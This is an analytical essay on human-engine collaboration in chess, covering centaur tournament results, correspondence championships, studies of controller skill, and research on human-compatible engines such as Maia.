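Before each round, players could also choose between playing as a centaur, which meant entering every move by hand, and letting an engine play automatically with an opening book, a stored collection of opening moves that the engine plays without calculating. Sixteen players always played as centaurs, and nine usually did but used an engine when they had other obligations. Three used mainly engines, and two used only engines.

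The prizes went to individual players, but Nickel also added up the results of games between centaurs and engines. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the centaurs led 53.5 to 42.5. Their average of 0.557 points per game corresponds to a lead of 40 Elo points. Because there were so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 84 points.

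The centaurs also had White in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of White and Black games they would have scored 54.4%, a lead of about 31 Elo points. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening, and almost vanished when they gained nothing there.

It also depended on which engine they faced:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses |
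|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Cryptic, a private engine that ran on some of the most powerful hardware in the tournament, scored evenly against the centaurs. The centaurs scored 58% against all the other engines. Some of the centaurs' lead over those engines may therefore have come from better hardware, although Cryptic's program and opening books were also different.

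Centaurs could combine several computers and several engines. Intagrand, a team of four people, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points out of 29 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The runner-up, Alvin Alcala, worked alone, but he rented servers with 16 and 24 cores and used three engines (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014). If two engines are better than one, a centaur with two can beat a lone engine even if the person contributes little. A simple program might do the same job, as MPC-MC does when it makes one copy of Stockfish check another.

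Alcala himself contributed to his win against Akhtar, who let an engine play automatically. The engine had lost to another centaur in the French Defence in an earlier round, so Alcala prepared the same opening, a closed one that he thought engines didn't understand, and won with a similar plan. This kind of advantage depends on a predictable opponent, and a better opening book or a little randomness would remove much of it.

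In another game, more steering would have helped. In round 9 Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but several engines scored it as about equal. He trusted them, played something else and got an equal ending. When Nickel tested the position later, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check by itself. When Nickel first entered the check and the obvious moves after it, Stockfish needed about half a minute to find the quiet rook sacrifice that makes the check work, though its benefit only appears some ten moves later. Houdini took 80 minutes to show the check as its choice. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on his move, so suggesting the check to the right engine could have won him the game.

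### Mistyped moves and mistaken resignations

Many of the centaurs' worst errors had nothing to do with chess. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014), Juan Molina, who played in the tournament, lists five games in which a mistake clearly changed the result. In three of them, somebody entered the wrong move, for instance by letting go of the mouse over the wrong square. Another involved an engine bug, and in the fifth a player lost an ending that endgame databases list as a draw.

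Molina adds ten games in which the effect is less clear. Four more had wrongly entered moves and two had doubtful resignations. Nickel notes that in one of those, a player short of time mistakenly assumed he had blundered. Another player left the board.

These 15 games are only about 3% of the 435 scheduled. But about two thirds of the games were draws, so these 15 may be a tenth of the games that somebody won. When Molina excluded such games, the top two players performed only 20 to 30 Elo points better than the third.

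An engine that plays automatically can't mistype a move, so these errors probably lost the centaurs points in their games against engines. The errors have nothing to do with a person's judgement of chess, and a better interface could prevent most of them. But they should count when assessing whether keeping a person in charge improves results, unless that person has a better interface.

### The last large event, in 2017

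By 2017, few such games had a winner. That spring, InfinityChess held the Ultimate Challenge tournament, with about 80 entrants and another $20,000 in prizes. Zor, an engine playing alone, finished first, and the best team of people and engines came third.

The order at the top means little because the leading players performed almost equally well. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, Molina, under the name Ozymandias, estimated each player's performance after removing forfeits and correcting for obvious accidents. He put Zor at 2600 and the three best regular centaurs between 2587 and 2589. These four drew between 85% and 90% of their games. Zor was also lucky to meet two much weaker opponents, the second of whom repeated the first one's losing opening up to move 26. In another thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, the centaur in third place, who writes as Thomas A. Anderson,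 complained that he had missed a better place only on a tie-break, which counted a game against someone who had then withdrawn.

In Molina's list, centaurs had four of the ten best performances over at least 15 games and three of the four worst. The playing-mode labels are not fully reliable, because Molina found eight games for which the tournament's files had recorded the wrong mode.

The players disagreed about what a person could still add. Patrik Schoupal, one of the three best centaurs, wrote in the same thread that people could no longer suggest anything the engines "don't already see". Molina thought centaurs still played better, but only negligibly, and called the choice "more a question of style than one of strength". Jef Kaan, who had played partly as a centaur, said he could still use other engines to get around Stockfish's positional flaws. Molina replied that Kaan's two wins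 were due in large part to his opponents' bad opening moves.

Thomas Zipproth, who built a widely used opening book, believed that most of the wins came from errors in opening books or from games against a few weak entrants. He had noticed about a year and a half earlier that engines could eventually solve almost any difficult opening position. The exceptions were very closed positions, fortresses (where the side that is behind has a defense that can't be broken) and some endgames. Engines had misjudged these positions for years, but by then such positions seldom decided a game.

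### When did the advantage end?

The best freestyle teams probably had an advantage over engines in 2007 and 2008, and by 2017 any advantage was too small to see in the results. The years between are harder to judge. Regan estimated that engines had caught up with the old freestyle finalists by 2013, but the human-engine teams of 2014 also had newer engines and were still ahead in Nickel's count. But a preliminary analysis by Regan and colleagues found no overall gain in quality over engines of the time in the 2014 games.

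The centaurs may have won by preparing for particular opponents. That would reconcile the last two findings, because good preparation can win a game without improving the average move. Alternatively, their lead in 2014 may have been partly luck, which is consistent with the margin of error.

Small advantages are very hard to detect at this level. If 90% of games are drawn, it would take about 480 games between centaurs and engines to establish a lead of ten Elo points at two standard errors. Both sides would also need the same engines, hardware and opening books, so that the only difference was the person, and none of these tournaments met that condition. Kasparov said in 2017 that he was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines, and the results don't rule it out. But the engines of 2017 still used hand-written evaluations, and Stockfish has become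 far stronger since then, so a person playing at tournament speed today would have fewer errors to correct than Schoupal did. Correspondence players, however, have days to look for them.

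## What do people still add in correspondence chess played with engines?

Correspondence players exchange moves over months or years, now through a web server. If people can still improve on an engine's play in any form of chess, it should be this one, because they have so much time.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship, and its rules require every rated event to allow computers (ICCF, 2026). Leonardo Ljubičić, a Croatian engineer who won the 28th championship, said in *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016) that players normally had 50 days for every ten moves. One ICCF event that began in 2024 gave each player 50 days at the start and five more for each of the first 50 moves. A championship final usually has 17 players, who all play each other at the same time, and lasts two years or more.

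Players can also search databases of millions of earlier games, including most of their opponents' games. For the end of the game they have tablebases, which list the result with perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. Once a game reaches one of these positions, nobody has to judge it, and in many events a player can claim the result by citing the tablebase.

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd championship in 2022, used two servers that together evaluate almost 100 million positions a second. In one game he let them run for five days or more on every move. But he says he chose the moves himself. He told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that computers are still "miserable planners", and he has published several games to support this.

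### An extra pawn that couldn't win

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards describes playing White against Carlos Cruzado Duenas. After 20 moves, engines of the time recommended that White castle, the only move given in a 2014 opening manual. Castling led to an ending where each side had a queen and a bishop and White had an extra pawn.

An extra pawn often wins, because it can advance to the far end of the board and become a queen. Here the bishops prevented that. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, and White's was on light squares while Black's was on dark ones. Black could blockade White's pawns by putting pieces on dark squares in front of them, where White's bishop could never attack those pieces. White kept the extra pawn but couldn't use it, and the game ended in a draw.

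An engine could get this wrong because White keeps the extra pawn but can never use it to win. If the engine follows the ending for 40 half-moves, White is still a pawn ahead at the end of every line, and the evaluation counts that pawn as an advantage.

Edwards offered a trade of rooks instead. A few moves later each player had five pawns, so Edwards no longer had an extra one, but no black pawn could stop his pawn on the left side of the board from advancing. Each side still had a rook, which can attack squares of both colours. Black's king had to stay near the pawn on the left, and White's king crossed the board to attack the pawns on the other side. The king took the first of these on move 66, 45 moves after Edwards offered the trade, and he won 11 moves later.

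Edwards knew that one kind of ending was a draw and judged that the other was a win, without calculating all this in advance. He says this judgement lay "well outside the horizon of the engines". He doesn't give the engines' scores, and his opponent may have missed a better defence. He also calls that period the "pre-neural net days", so a current engine might well choose the rook move by itself.

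### Thirty-seven moves to push one pawn

Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov, from the final that began in 2020, is a better test of what a person can do with recent engines. Edwards chose an unusual opening because Osipov had once played inaccurately against it, and because it would lead to a position where the pawns blocked each other and he could rearrange his pieces at leisure.

By move 27 Edwards had such a position. He believed White could break through on the right side of the board if Black advanced the b-pawn, the second from the left as White sees it, three squares from b6 to b3. White's king could then shelter in the left corner while the rooks and pawns attacked on the other side. Black had no reason to push the pawn, so Edwards kept moving his pieces to create threats that would leave Black no good alternative.

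Edwards was also working against the fifty-move rule, which makes the game a draw if each side plays 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After Black moved another pawn on move 33, the players manoeuvred for 37 moves before the b-pawn went to b5 on move 71. Edwards thought he could force it one square further, but not within 50 moves. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

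Thirty-seven moves are 74 half-moves, far more than the 40 or 50 that engines nominally reach. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) reports that during much of this manoeuvring the engine gave more than a dozen moves the same score, however deeply it searched. The engine helped him find the best square for each piece but could not show him what purpose the pieces should serve.

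The equal scores could also mean that the position was a draw and a dozen moves kept it a draw, in which case an engine that understood it perfectly would score them all the same. The result is consistent with that. The game is good evidence that a person can have a plan the engine doesn't have, but it provides little evidence that the plan was worth anything. At most, the plan gave Osipov, who had engines of his own, many chances to make a mistake, and he made none.

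### Moves that an engine has to be shown

The clearest case of a person improving on the engine's choice is Edwards's 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to let Black trap and win a knight. Edwards writes that engines rejected the move for days. But if Black goes after the knight, White can give up the bishop for a pawn next to Black's king and start a winning attack. Once Edwards set up the position after this sacrifice, the engine confirmed, at very high depth, that White was winning.

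The sacrifice comes only eight half-moves after the bishop move, close enough for the engine to find. Edwards suspects that the program stopped looking closely at a line in which White appeared to lose a piece. He knew what to look for because he had written a book about this type of sacrifice. Lobanov saw the danger just in time and avoided it, but his position was already bad and he lost.

Here Edwards was steering the engine rather than overriding it. But he also attributes his win over Lobanov partly to having better computers than Russian players could get.

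Ljubičić works in a similar way. He told Fischer that people contribute mainly by choosing the opening and steering the engine towards or away from certain positions. Because engines discard so many moves early, he relies mainly on a "Next Best" command, which makes the engine look for an alternative to its first choice. Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, described an even more systematic method to Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. He lists all the pawn moves, then all the knight moves, and so on, and has the engine examine candidates of each type.

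Ljubičić also watches how the score changes as the search goes deeper. In an ending that helped him win the championship, his engines suggested a rook move, but its score was not improving with depth. He took this as a sign that the move led nowhere and brought his king forward instead. He never found a clear win himself. He says the win emerged move by move from the engines' calculation.

Much of the human work happens before the game starts and draws on knowledge of the opponent that the engine lacks. Ljubičić collects each opponent's games and looks for a weakness in their openings. In that same game, he aimed from his first move for a position he reached 20 moves later.

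### From twelve wins to ten champions

All this work has produced fewer and fewer wins. The table shows how many more games the champion won than lost. Berliner's score comes from *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The scores for the 24th and 29th finals come from ICCF's cross-tables, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

| Final | Years | Champion | Wins minus losses |
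|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–68 | Hans Berliner | +12 |
| 24th | 2009–11 | Marjan Šemrl | +6 |
| 28th | 2013–16 | Leonardo Ljubičić | +4 |
| 29th | 2015–18 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | Jon Edwards | +2 |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | ten joint champions | +1 |

Berliner played without engines and finished three points ahead of the field. Edwards finished level with three others, and his +2 score overstates what he achieved at the board.

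In the 32nd final, 119 of the 136 games were draws. Steffen Bock lost 13 of the other 17, and he seems to have stopped playing. The federation's records of his games against Boris Blitsko (ICCF) and Rainer Zajontz (ICCF) both end on Bock's turn to move. A contributor to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a thread on the US Chess forum, checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even.

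Edwards's two wins were against Bock and Miroslav Michalek. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes the win over Michalek to a trivial blunder, which must have come from entering the wrong move. Edwards confirms that he won one game through a clerical error. So he became world champion without outplaying anybody in the final, although he had won games in earlier rounds to reach it.

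Even the tie-break depended on the clerical error. Edwards and three others were tied on 9 points with two wins each. The next criterion adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with. Edwards had 68.25 and the others had 68. All four had beaten Bock, but Edwards's other win was over Michalek, who finished half a point higher than the other players the remaining three had beaten.

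Of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock, four had a winner, including the one with the wrong move. The Spectator counts only one ordinary win among them, Osipov's against Thomas Schwetlick, although the cross-table shows two more.

In the next final, nobody won a game through play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counts 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 awarded because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the tournament. Six players drew with Dronov, presumably before his death. The other ten each received a win and shared the title.

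The federation has since changed its rules, and a dead player's unfinished games now usually go to adjudicators. If adjudicators had declared those ten games drawn, all 17 players would have finished with 8 points out of 16. The ICCF requires a score above 50% for first place in its championship events, so a final like that would apparently have no champion.

Players may be losing interest. The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because Tani could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. He also doubted he could fill the 35th and proposed postponing it to 2027.

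### Do the draws show that people add nothing?

Many chess players think people add little. A reader commenting on *A 30 month tournament* (Fischer, 2016), a report on Ljubičić's victory, asked to be convinced that the engine doesn't do 90% of the work. In 2025 another reader commented that correspondence chess was no longer necessary, since engine championships do the same thing without people.

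The other possible explanation is that chess is a draw if both sides play well. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in the nineteenth century that all experts accepted this. If it is true, a player who never makes a losing mistake draws even against an opponent who understands the position far better. People could then be improving the moves without changing the results.

The number of draws doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict nearly the same results. Suppose an expert with an engine wins one game in 50 against an engine alone and never loses. The expert scores 0.51 per game, a lead of only 7 Elo points. In the 16 games of a championship final, this expert would win no games about 72% of the time.

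The draws do suggest, though, that these players rarely replace good moves with bad ones, since a person who often did so would lose games. Apart from Bock, no player in the 32nd final lost more than two games, and the players of the 33rd did not lose any to each other. In terms of the break-even condition, these controllers spoil very few good choices, or at least few that matter. They have time to test every idea before they play it, which most of the clinicians who overruled an AI did not. So although they no longer add much, they are a poor example of the claim that a weaker person will do harm.

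The players' own accounts are consistent with a human contribution that used to be real and is now very small. Edwards argues that the best players draw because they have all learned to work with engines and put in huge amounts of time. He challenges anyone who thinks they could do as well by running Stockfish on a laptop to prove it. But he also says that in three of his games with Black in the final, the computer was allowed to find the draw because his opponents had chosen openings that made this easy. In his paper from the same year, he writes that the main hope left for people may be long manoeuvring in blocked positions, as in his game with Osipov, which he didn't win.

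Ljubičić was already less optimistic in 2016. About 87.5% of the games in his own final had been draws, and he told Fischer that chess at this level was getting close to being solved. Morrow said in 2018 that a player who only repeated the engine's moves could reach a fairly decent rating but not the top. But he expected that a careful player would soon be able to choose safe openings and never lose.

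Some evidence from that period suggests that the players differed in skill. Dronov won three finals between 2007 and 2018. Ljubičić won the 28th final and came third in the 29th, with two wins and no losses. Repeated success like this is unlikely to be luck. ChessBase, reporting on the 28th final, took it as proof that correspondence chess is more than copying an engine.

That goes too far, since a player can also succeed repeatedly by having faster computers or more free time. Edwards says the Russian team finished near the bottom of a recent Olympiad, the team world championship, mainly because it lacked computing power. But Morrow was ranked ninth in the United States with a computer he had used since 2008, which suggests that method also mattered, at least until 2018. Championship results since then show no sign that people improve the moves, though a small improvement would not be visible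 in them.

### Changing the rules to separate the players

The federation and its players have tried several ways to reduce draws. Some of these could also make it easier to measure what people add.

One optional tie-break rewards players for predicting their opponents' moves. During a set part of the game, each player submits a reply in advance to a move the opponent might make, and gets a point if the opponent makes it. If the game is drawn, the player with more points wins the tie-break. This will rank the players, but predicting a move is a different skill from improving one. Prediction may even be easy if both players mostly follow the same engine.

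*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at about 98% in many tournaments. The retired physicist Venceslav Rutar devised a scoring system that divides the points for a draw according to the pieces left on the board. A win counts 5–0, a draw with equal material 2–2, and a draw in which one side has more material 3–1. The system would record some advantages that ordinary scoring of draws does not. Nickel organised a test of it with 13 strong players and 78 games, starting in November 2025. A reader objected that the side with more material does not always have better chances, and that players would avoid sacrifices.

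The system also changes the goal. Current engines gain little from keeping an extra pawn in a drawn position, so a person who steers them towards 3–1 draws could be useful until somebody adapts an engine to the new scoring. This would be evidence that people are good at choosing a goal for the engine, but little evidence about whether they find better moves under the normal rules.

Starting from lopsided openings, as engine testers do, seems more promising, because a small improvement can then decide the game. Harvey Williamson, who entered an ICCF tournament of this kind, wrote in the TalkChess thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that he was glad to play where 99% of the games would not be draws. He may be exaggerating, and if one side wins almost every game from an opening, the results are as uninformative as draws. Openings where a win and a draw are both possible measure skill best.

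The ICCF has not tried to bring back chess without engines. According to its *Report of the Rules Director* (2025), a separate division without them did not get majority support in the Rules Committee.

### The missing experiment

None of these tournaments compares a person using an engine with an engine playing alone, because every entrant is a person using an engine. The obvious experiment is a match between an expert like Edwards, with all his usual tools, and an engine whose operator only enters its moves.

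Both sides would need equal software and hardware, as in a fair freestyle test, and also the same number of days per move. They would play each opening twice, once with each colour. The expert should not be allowed to repeat a winning line, since the repeated wins would show only that the engine is predictable.

The match would also need a third participant, a program that steers the engine automatically. It could exclude the engine's first choice, examine the other moves and go back over critical positions, much as Morrow and Ljubičić do by hand. If the program did as well as the expert, the extra searching would explain the improvement. If the expert did better, the difference would be a fair estimate of what their chess knowledge adds.

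This experiment would take far too long if the games began from the normal starting position. Five wins and no losses would be reasonable evidence that the expert is stronger, because a given side has a one in 32 chance of winning the first five decisive games between equal opponents. An expert who wins one game in 50 would need about 250 games to get five wins, which would take about 31 years at 16 games every two years. With well-chosen lopsided openings, the match might need only a few dozen games.

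The closest thing to such a match is an informal game from February 2021. In the TalkChess thread *Centaur vs Unassisted Engine*, MonteCarlo ran an engine with a neural-network evaluation against Jef Kaan, who had also played in the 2017 freestyle event. Kaan had White and used several engines. MonteCarlo's engine had no tablebases and started from scratch on each move, with one to two hours to think.

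After 15 moves, Kaan wrote that he didn't think he could win. At move 20, in a level position, he offered a draw for the second time and congratulated MonteCarlo. He concluded that an engine with this much time hardly needs an opening book. He also concluded that his method of combining several engines had become "cumbersome", because it takes computing power away from a single deep search.

We can learn very little from this one game, because a draw was by far the most likely result whether or not Kaan added anything. The conditions were also unequal. Kaan had more time and more engines, but apparently a slower computer. He said he was not an absolute top correspondence player, and MonteCarlo was surprised that he chose quiet lines that engines handle well. Another participant complained that two hours on an ordinary computer was unfair to the engine, and offered to bet that it would be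 practically unbeatable with a day per move, a fast machine and a good opening book.

Mike Babigian predicted in the same thread that, in a proper match of hundreds of games, a top engine on good hardware would draw nearly all its games against the correspondence champions. He thought the champions would still win occasionally by preparing openings that lead to positions the engine misjudges, which he called "exploiting holes in engine understanding". He added that such openings take enormous resources to find, and that players who find one keep it secret until an opponent falls into it.

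## What makes one controller better than another?

Two amateurs won the first big freestyle tournament ahead of grandmasters, and Dronov won three correspondence finals, so some people seem to be better controllers than others. Individual cases can't show whether the reason is chess strength, skill with engines or a faster computer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) examines the question using the records of 112 players who had competed both with and without engines.

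### The same players with and without engines

The researchers gathered data from the official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017, identified the people behind the aliases, and added those people's ordinary tournament games since 2000. In the engine tournaments, the program chose every move, but a person had selected the program and set it up.

| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
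|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in half-moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |

In ordinary chess, an extra 183 Elo points (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur chess, the same increase had no detectable effect on winning and cut the chance of losing by only about 2 percentage points. In engine chess, it had no detectable effect on wins, draws or losses, as one would expect when the person doesn't choose the moves. These estimates allow for the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces, the time limit and several other factors.

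Engines probably did this by catching blunders. Judged by Stockfish 10, players made especially bad moves 16% as often in centaur games as in ordinary ones, and especially good moves 42% as often. A grandmaster's skill at avoiding tactical mistakes gives little advantage over an amateur whose engine catches the same mistakes.

The engine's rating didn't predict results either, nor did the choice between Stockfish, Komodo and other engines. Engine strength may still matter. Anyone could download a very strong engine for little or no money, so the players' engines probably differed too little for the analysis to detect an effect.

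### A rating for skill with engines

Some players still did better than others. Krakowski and colleagues gave each player separate ratings for centaur chess and engine chess, based on the player's earlier results in each format, and tested whether these ratings predicted later results.

A centaur rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points, about a third of the effect that chess strength has in ordinary chess. It did not significantly reduce the chance of losing. In engine chess, where people set up engines to play, a rating one standard deviation higher cut the chance of losing by 8.4 points but did not significantly raise the chance of winning.

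The centaur result is fairly solid statistically, but the engine result is not. If 77% of the 122 engine games were drawn, only about 28 had a winner, and the researchers had to estimate the effects of a player's country, age and much else from those few games. When they added the engine's rating, which left only 74 games, the result was no longer significant. It was also not significant for the same 74 games without that rating, so they attributed the change to the smaller sample. The size of the effect is doubtful too, because the 8.4 points don't fit the effect per rating point printed beside them.

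A more basic problem is that the skill measure consists of past results. People who did well with engines tended to keep doing well, but the cause could be anything that lasts from one tournament to the next. A player with an expensive computer, a secret opening book or plenty of free time would get a high "skill" rating, and the analysis has no variable for these. The researchers knew they might be predicting results from results, so they also tried a different measure, the number of different engines a player had used in earlier tournaments. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. This is some evidence of real know-how, though keen players with good equipment probably also try more engines. The number of centaur or engine games someone had played made no difference.

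### Is it separate from skill at chess?

Krakowski and colleagues conclude that skill with engines is unrelated to chess strength, or even negatively related to it. Their direct test is weaker than it sounds because it compares each player with the same player at other times. It measures whether people became better centaurs as their Elo ratings rose, not whether grandmasters are better centaurs than amateurs. The earlier finding that Elo ratings hardly predicted centaur results is better evidence, since that analysis compares strong players with weak ones.

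Even there, the strong players may not have been typical. The average Elo rating in centaur chess fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014, as most of the strongest players left. The same analysis limited to 2005 to 2008, when many of them were still taking part, gave similar results.

The study also covers the winners of 20 centaur and engine tournaments and gives some background on 12 of them. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in the field. Only six had an official chess rating, and those six averaged 1,994, a decent club level. The study gives no such figures for the people who lost, so it doesn't show that programmers make the best controllers. Most of the winners would be programmers anyway if most of the entrants were.

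The study also compares players only within each format. It therefore supports one part of Kasparov's claim about process, that a weaker chess player can be the better controller, but doesn't test the other, that such a player beats a strong engine playing alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that showing synergy requires results for the person, the engine and the team on the same measure. Without those results, a good centaur could just be someone who spoils fewer of the engine's moves than other centaurs do. In terms of the break-even condition, we can't tell whether the better controllers repaired more errors or made fewer bad overrides.

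### What do good controllers do?

One controller might do better than another by picking the engine that suits a position, adjusting its settings, building its opening book, running several engines and comparing them, or deciding which moves to search at length. Krakowski and colleagues add ideas from chess forums and tournament reports, such as tuning an engine to exploit a weakness in the opponent's engine or choosing unusual settings to surprise the opponent.

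After an extensive search, the researchers found no source explaining exactly how people add value in engine tournaments. They suspect that players keep their settings secret, which makes sense because future opponents might read them. The freestyle players who described their methods mostly talked about preparing openings and checking one engine against another, but winners' accounts don't establish why they won. A useful experiment would give a few dozen controllers the same engine, computer and opening book, then take away one freedom at a time. If the controllers' ranking stayed the same when nobody could choose their own openings, opening preparation would not explain it.

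### Programs that predict what a person will play

An experiment like that would take years with real people, so researchers have instead built programs that imitate human players and can play thousands of games overnight.

Weakening an engine is a poor way to imitate a weak player, because the weakened engine makes different mistakes from the ones people make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) limited Stockfish to various search depths and measured how often it chose the move that a person had played. At a depth of 15 half-moves it matched at most 41% of moves, and at a depth of five only 35%. The strongest version was generally the best at predicting even fairly weak players.

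Their own program, Maia, is a neural network trained on games that people played on the website Lichess. It has nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. Maia uses the position and the last few moves to predict the move a player of that level would most likely make. It doesn't search, and adding a search made its predictions worse. The best version matched almost 53% of human moves, compared with 46% for the best version of the engine Leela. Each version of Maia was also most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on, while no version of Stockfish or Leela matched a particular skill level in this way.

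*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves in a test where the original Maia matches 51.6%. No program could get close to 100%, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves. So Maia is a useful stand-in for a person, but it plays a different move nearly half the time.

### Knowing chess or knowing the partners

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) used Maia to separate two things a controller might be good at. It paired a 1900-rated Maia with a similarly strong version of Leela that didn't search. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" picked between them. The team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish.

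| Who chose the moves | Points per game |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team, managed by a shallow Stockfish | 0.48 |
| Team, managed by a deeper Stockfish (best result) | 0.50 |
| Team, managed by a network trained on the team's results | 0.54 |

The trained manager was given only the position, not the two suggested moves. It had learned from the outcomes of earlier games whether Maia or Leela tended to do better in similar positions. The team still scored higher under this manager than under a Stockfish that would have scored about 0.94 playing its own moves.

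Stockfish was a poor manager because it scored each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A move may be excellent for a player who knows how to continue but bad for Maia. The paper compares this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in imagining what others don't know.

This fits the idea that a controller can be good with engines without being very good at chess, but it doesn't mean chess knowledge is useless. The researchers found that the trained manager had learned to give more attention to pieces under attack, although nobody had taught it the rules. They think a person who knew no chess would probably fail as a centaur. Even the weaker of the two amateurs who won in 2005 was a rated player.

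The advantage of knowing the partners also shrank as the partners became less equal. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. With the first of these, both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone, but Stockfish was now the better manager. With the two strongest, neither manager improved on Leela. An "oracle" that tested each choice by playing the game on against the actual opponent found many improvements, so Maia could still help, but real controllers can't preview their games like this. Maia's useful contributions were rare, and the managers couldn't identify them.

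### Is the strongest engine the best partner?

If a person may have to continue from the engine's move, the engine too should perhaps choose moves that the person can follow up. Grandmaster Nakamura has said that he does this with weaker partners in hand-and-brain chess, a team game where one player, the "brain", names a type of piece and the other, the "hand", chooses a move with it.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested engines as partners in two games. One was hand-and-brain chess, with the strong engine as the brain. In the other, a coin toss before each move decided which partner made it, and the partners couldn't consult. In the main tests, the weak partner was the 1100-rated Maia, which plays like someone in roughly the bottom fifth of Lichess players. The standard strong partner was a version of Leela that the researchers estimated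 at about 3050 Elo.

They built three alternatives to Leela:

- Tree is Maia with a search added, so it looks ahead on the assumption that everyone plays like Maia.
- Expector has models of the other players. It calculates the team's average chance of winning after the next couple of half-moves, whoever turns out to make them.
- Attuned is Leela after further training on 10,000 games played by mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

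Each one played with a Maia partner against Leela and another Maia. The table gives its share of the points in these games, and the last column gives its share in ordinary chess against Leela, with no partners.

| Strong partner | Coin toss | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
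| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The 12.5% is for the coin-toss version of Attuned. The hand-and-brain version scored 4.5%.)

All three engines were better partners than Leela, although they were far weaker. Weakness alone did not make an engine a good partner, though, since a second Maia in the strong partner's place lost badly.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one move gives an 80% chance of winning if the team finds the only good follow-up and 30% if it doesn't, while another gives 70% whatever the team does next. Leela would choose the first, because it would find the follow-up. But if a coin toss decides who moves next and Maia finds the follow-up 40% of the time, the first move is worth only

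0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%) = 65%,

so the second move is better for this team.

The games show the same trade-off. In Expector's coin-toss matches, its own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner.

In hand-and-brain chess, the strong partner's instruction can also be misunderstood. Leela might choose one knight move and say "knight", and Maia might play a different one. In the matches against Tree, this happened on about a fifth of the moves by Leela's team, and the move played was on average 2 points worse than the one Maia would have played alone. On another fifth of the moves, Maia switched to the move Leela had chosen and gained about 5 points.

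### How much of this would help a person?

Much of Expector's success came from setting traps for the other team's Maia, which doesn't help a controller who only wants to make good decisions. Hamade and colleagues built one version that only tried to trick the opposing Maia, which scored 62.5%, and another that only tried to help its own, which scored 57%. By the Elo formula, 57% is a lead of about 50 points, compared with almost 120 for the full version. The 50-point lead is the better guide to how much a compatible engine might help its partner.

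The engines' results also depended on how well they were fitted to their partner. With a 1900-rated Maia in place of the 1100-rated one, Tree's score in the coin-toss game fell from 56.5% to 41.5%, probably because the better player didn't fall for its traps. Engines built for the stronger Maia coped better with the weaker one, still scoring between 51% and 55%. With models of 23 individual Lichess players as partners, Expector had only a general Maia of about the right strength to go by, and its median score was 53.3%. The partner's style matters as well as its level, since Expector and Attuned both lost, with 44%, when paired with a weakened Stockfish of the same strength as the 1100-rated Maia.

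The rules of both games are also unusual because they stop Leela from making every move or showing which move it would play. Without that restriction, the team could play every move at Leela's level. Correspondence players are close to this situation because they can consult the engine again before each move. They never have to handle the positions it leads them into alone, so the strongest engine is probably still the best one for them.

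It's different for someone who has to take over halfway, like the driver of a car that hands back control, or someone who studies with an engine and then plays without it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that in chess training, the lines engines recommend are often too hard for most players to follow, particularly non-experts. Such a person may do better with a slightly worse move that they know how to continue.

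### People playing with Maia

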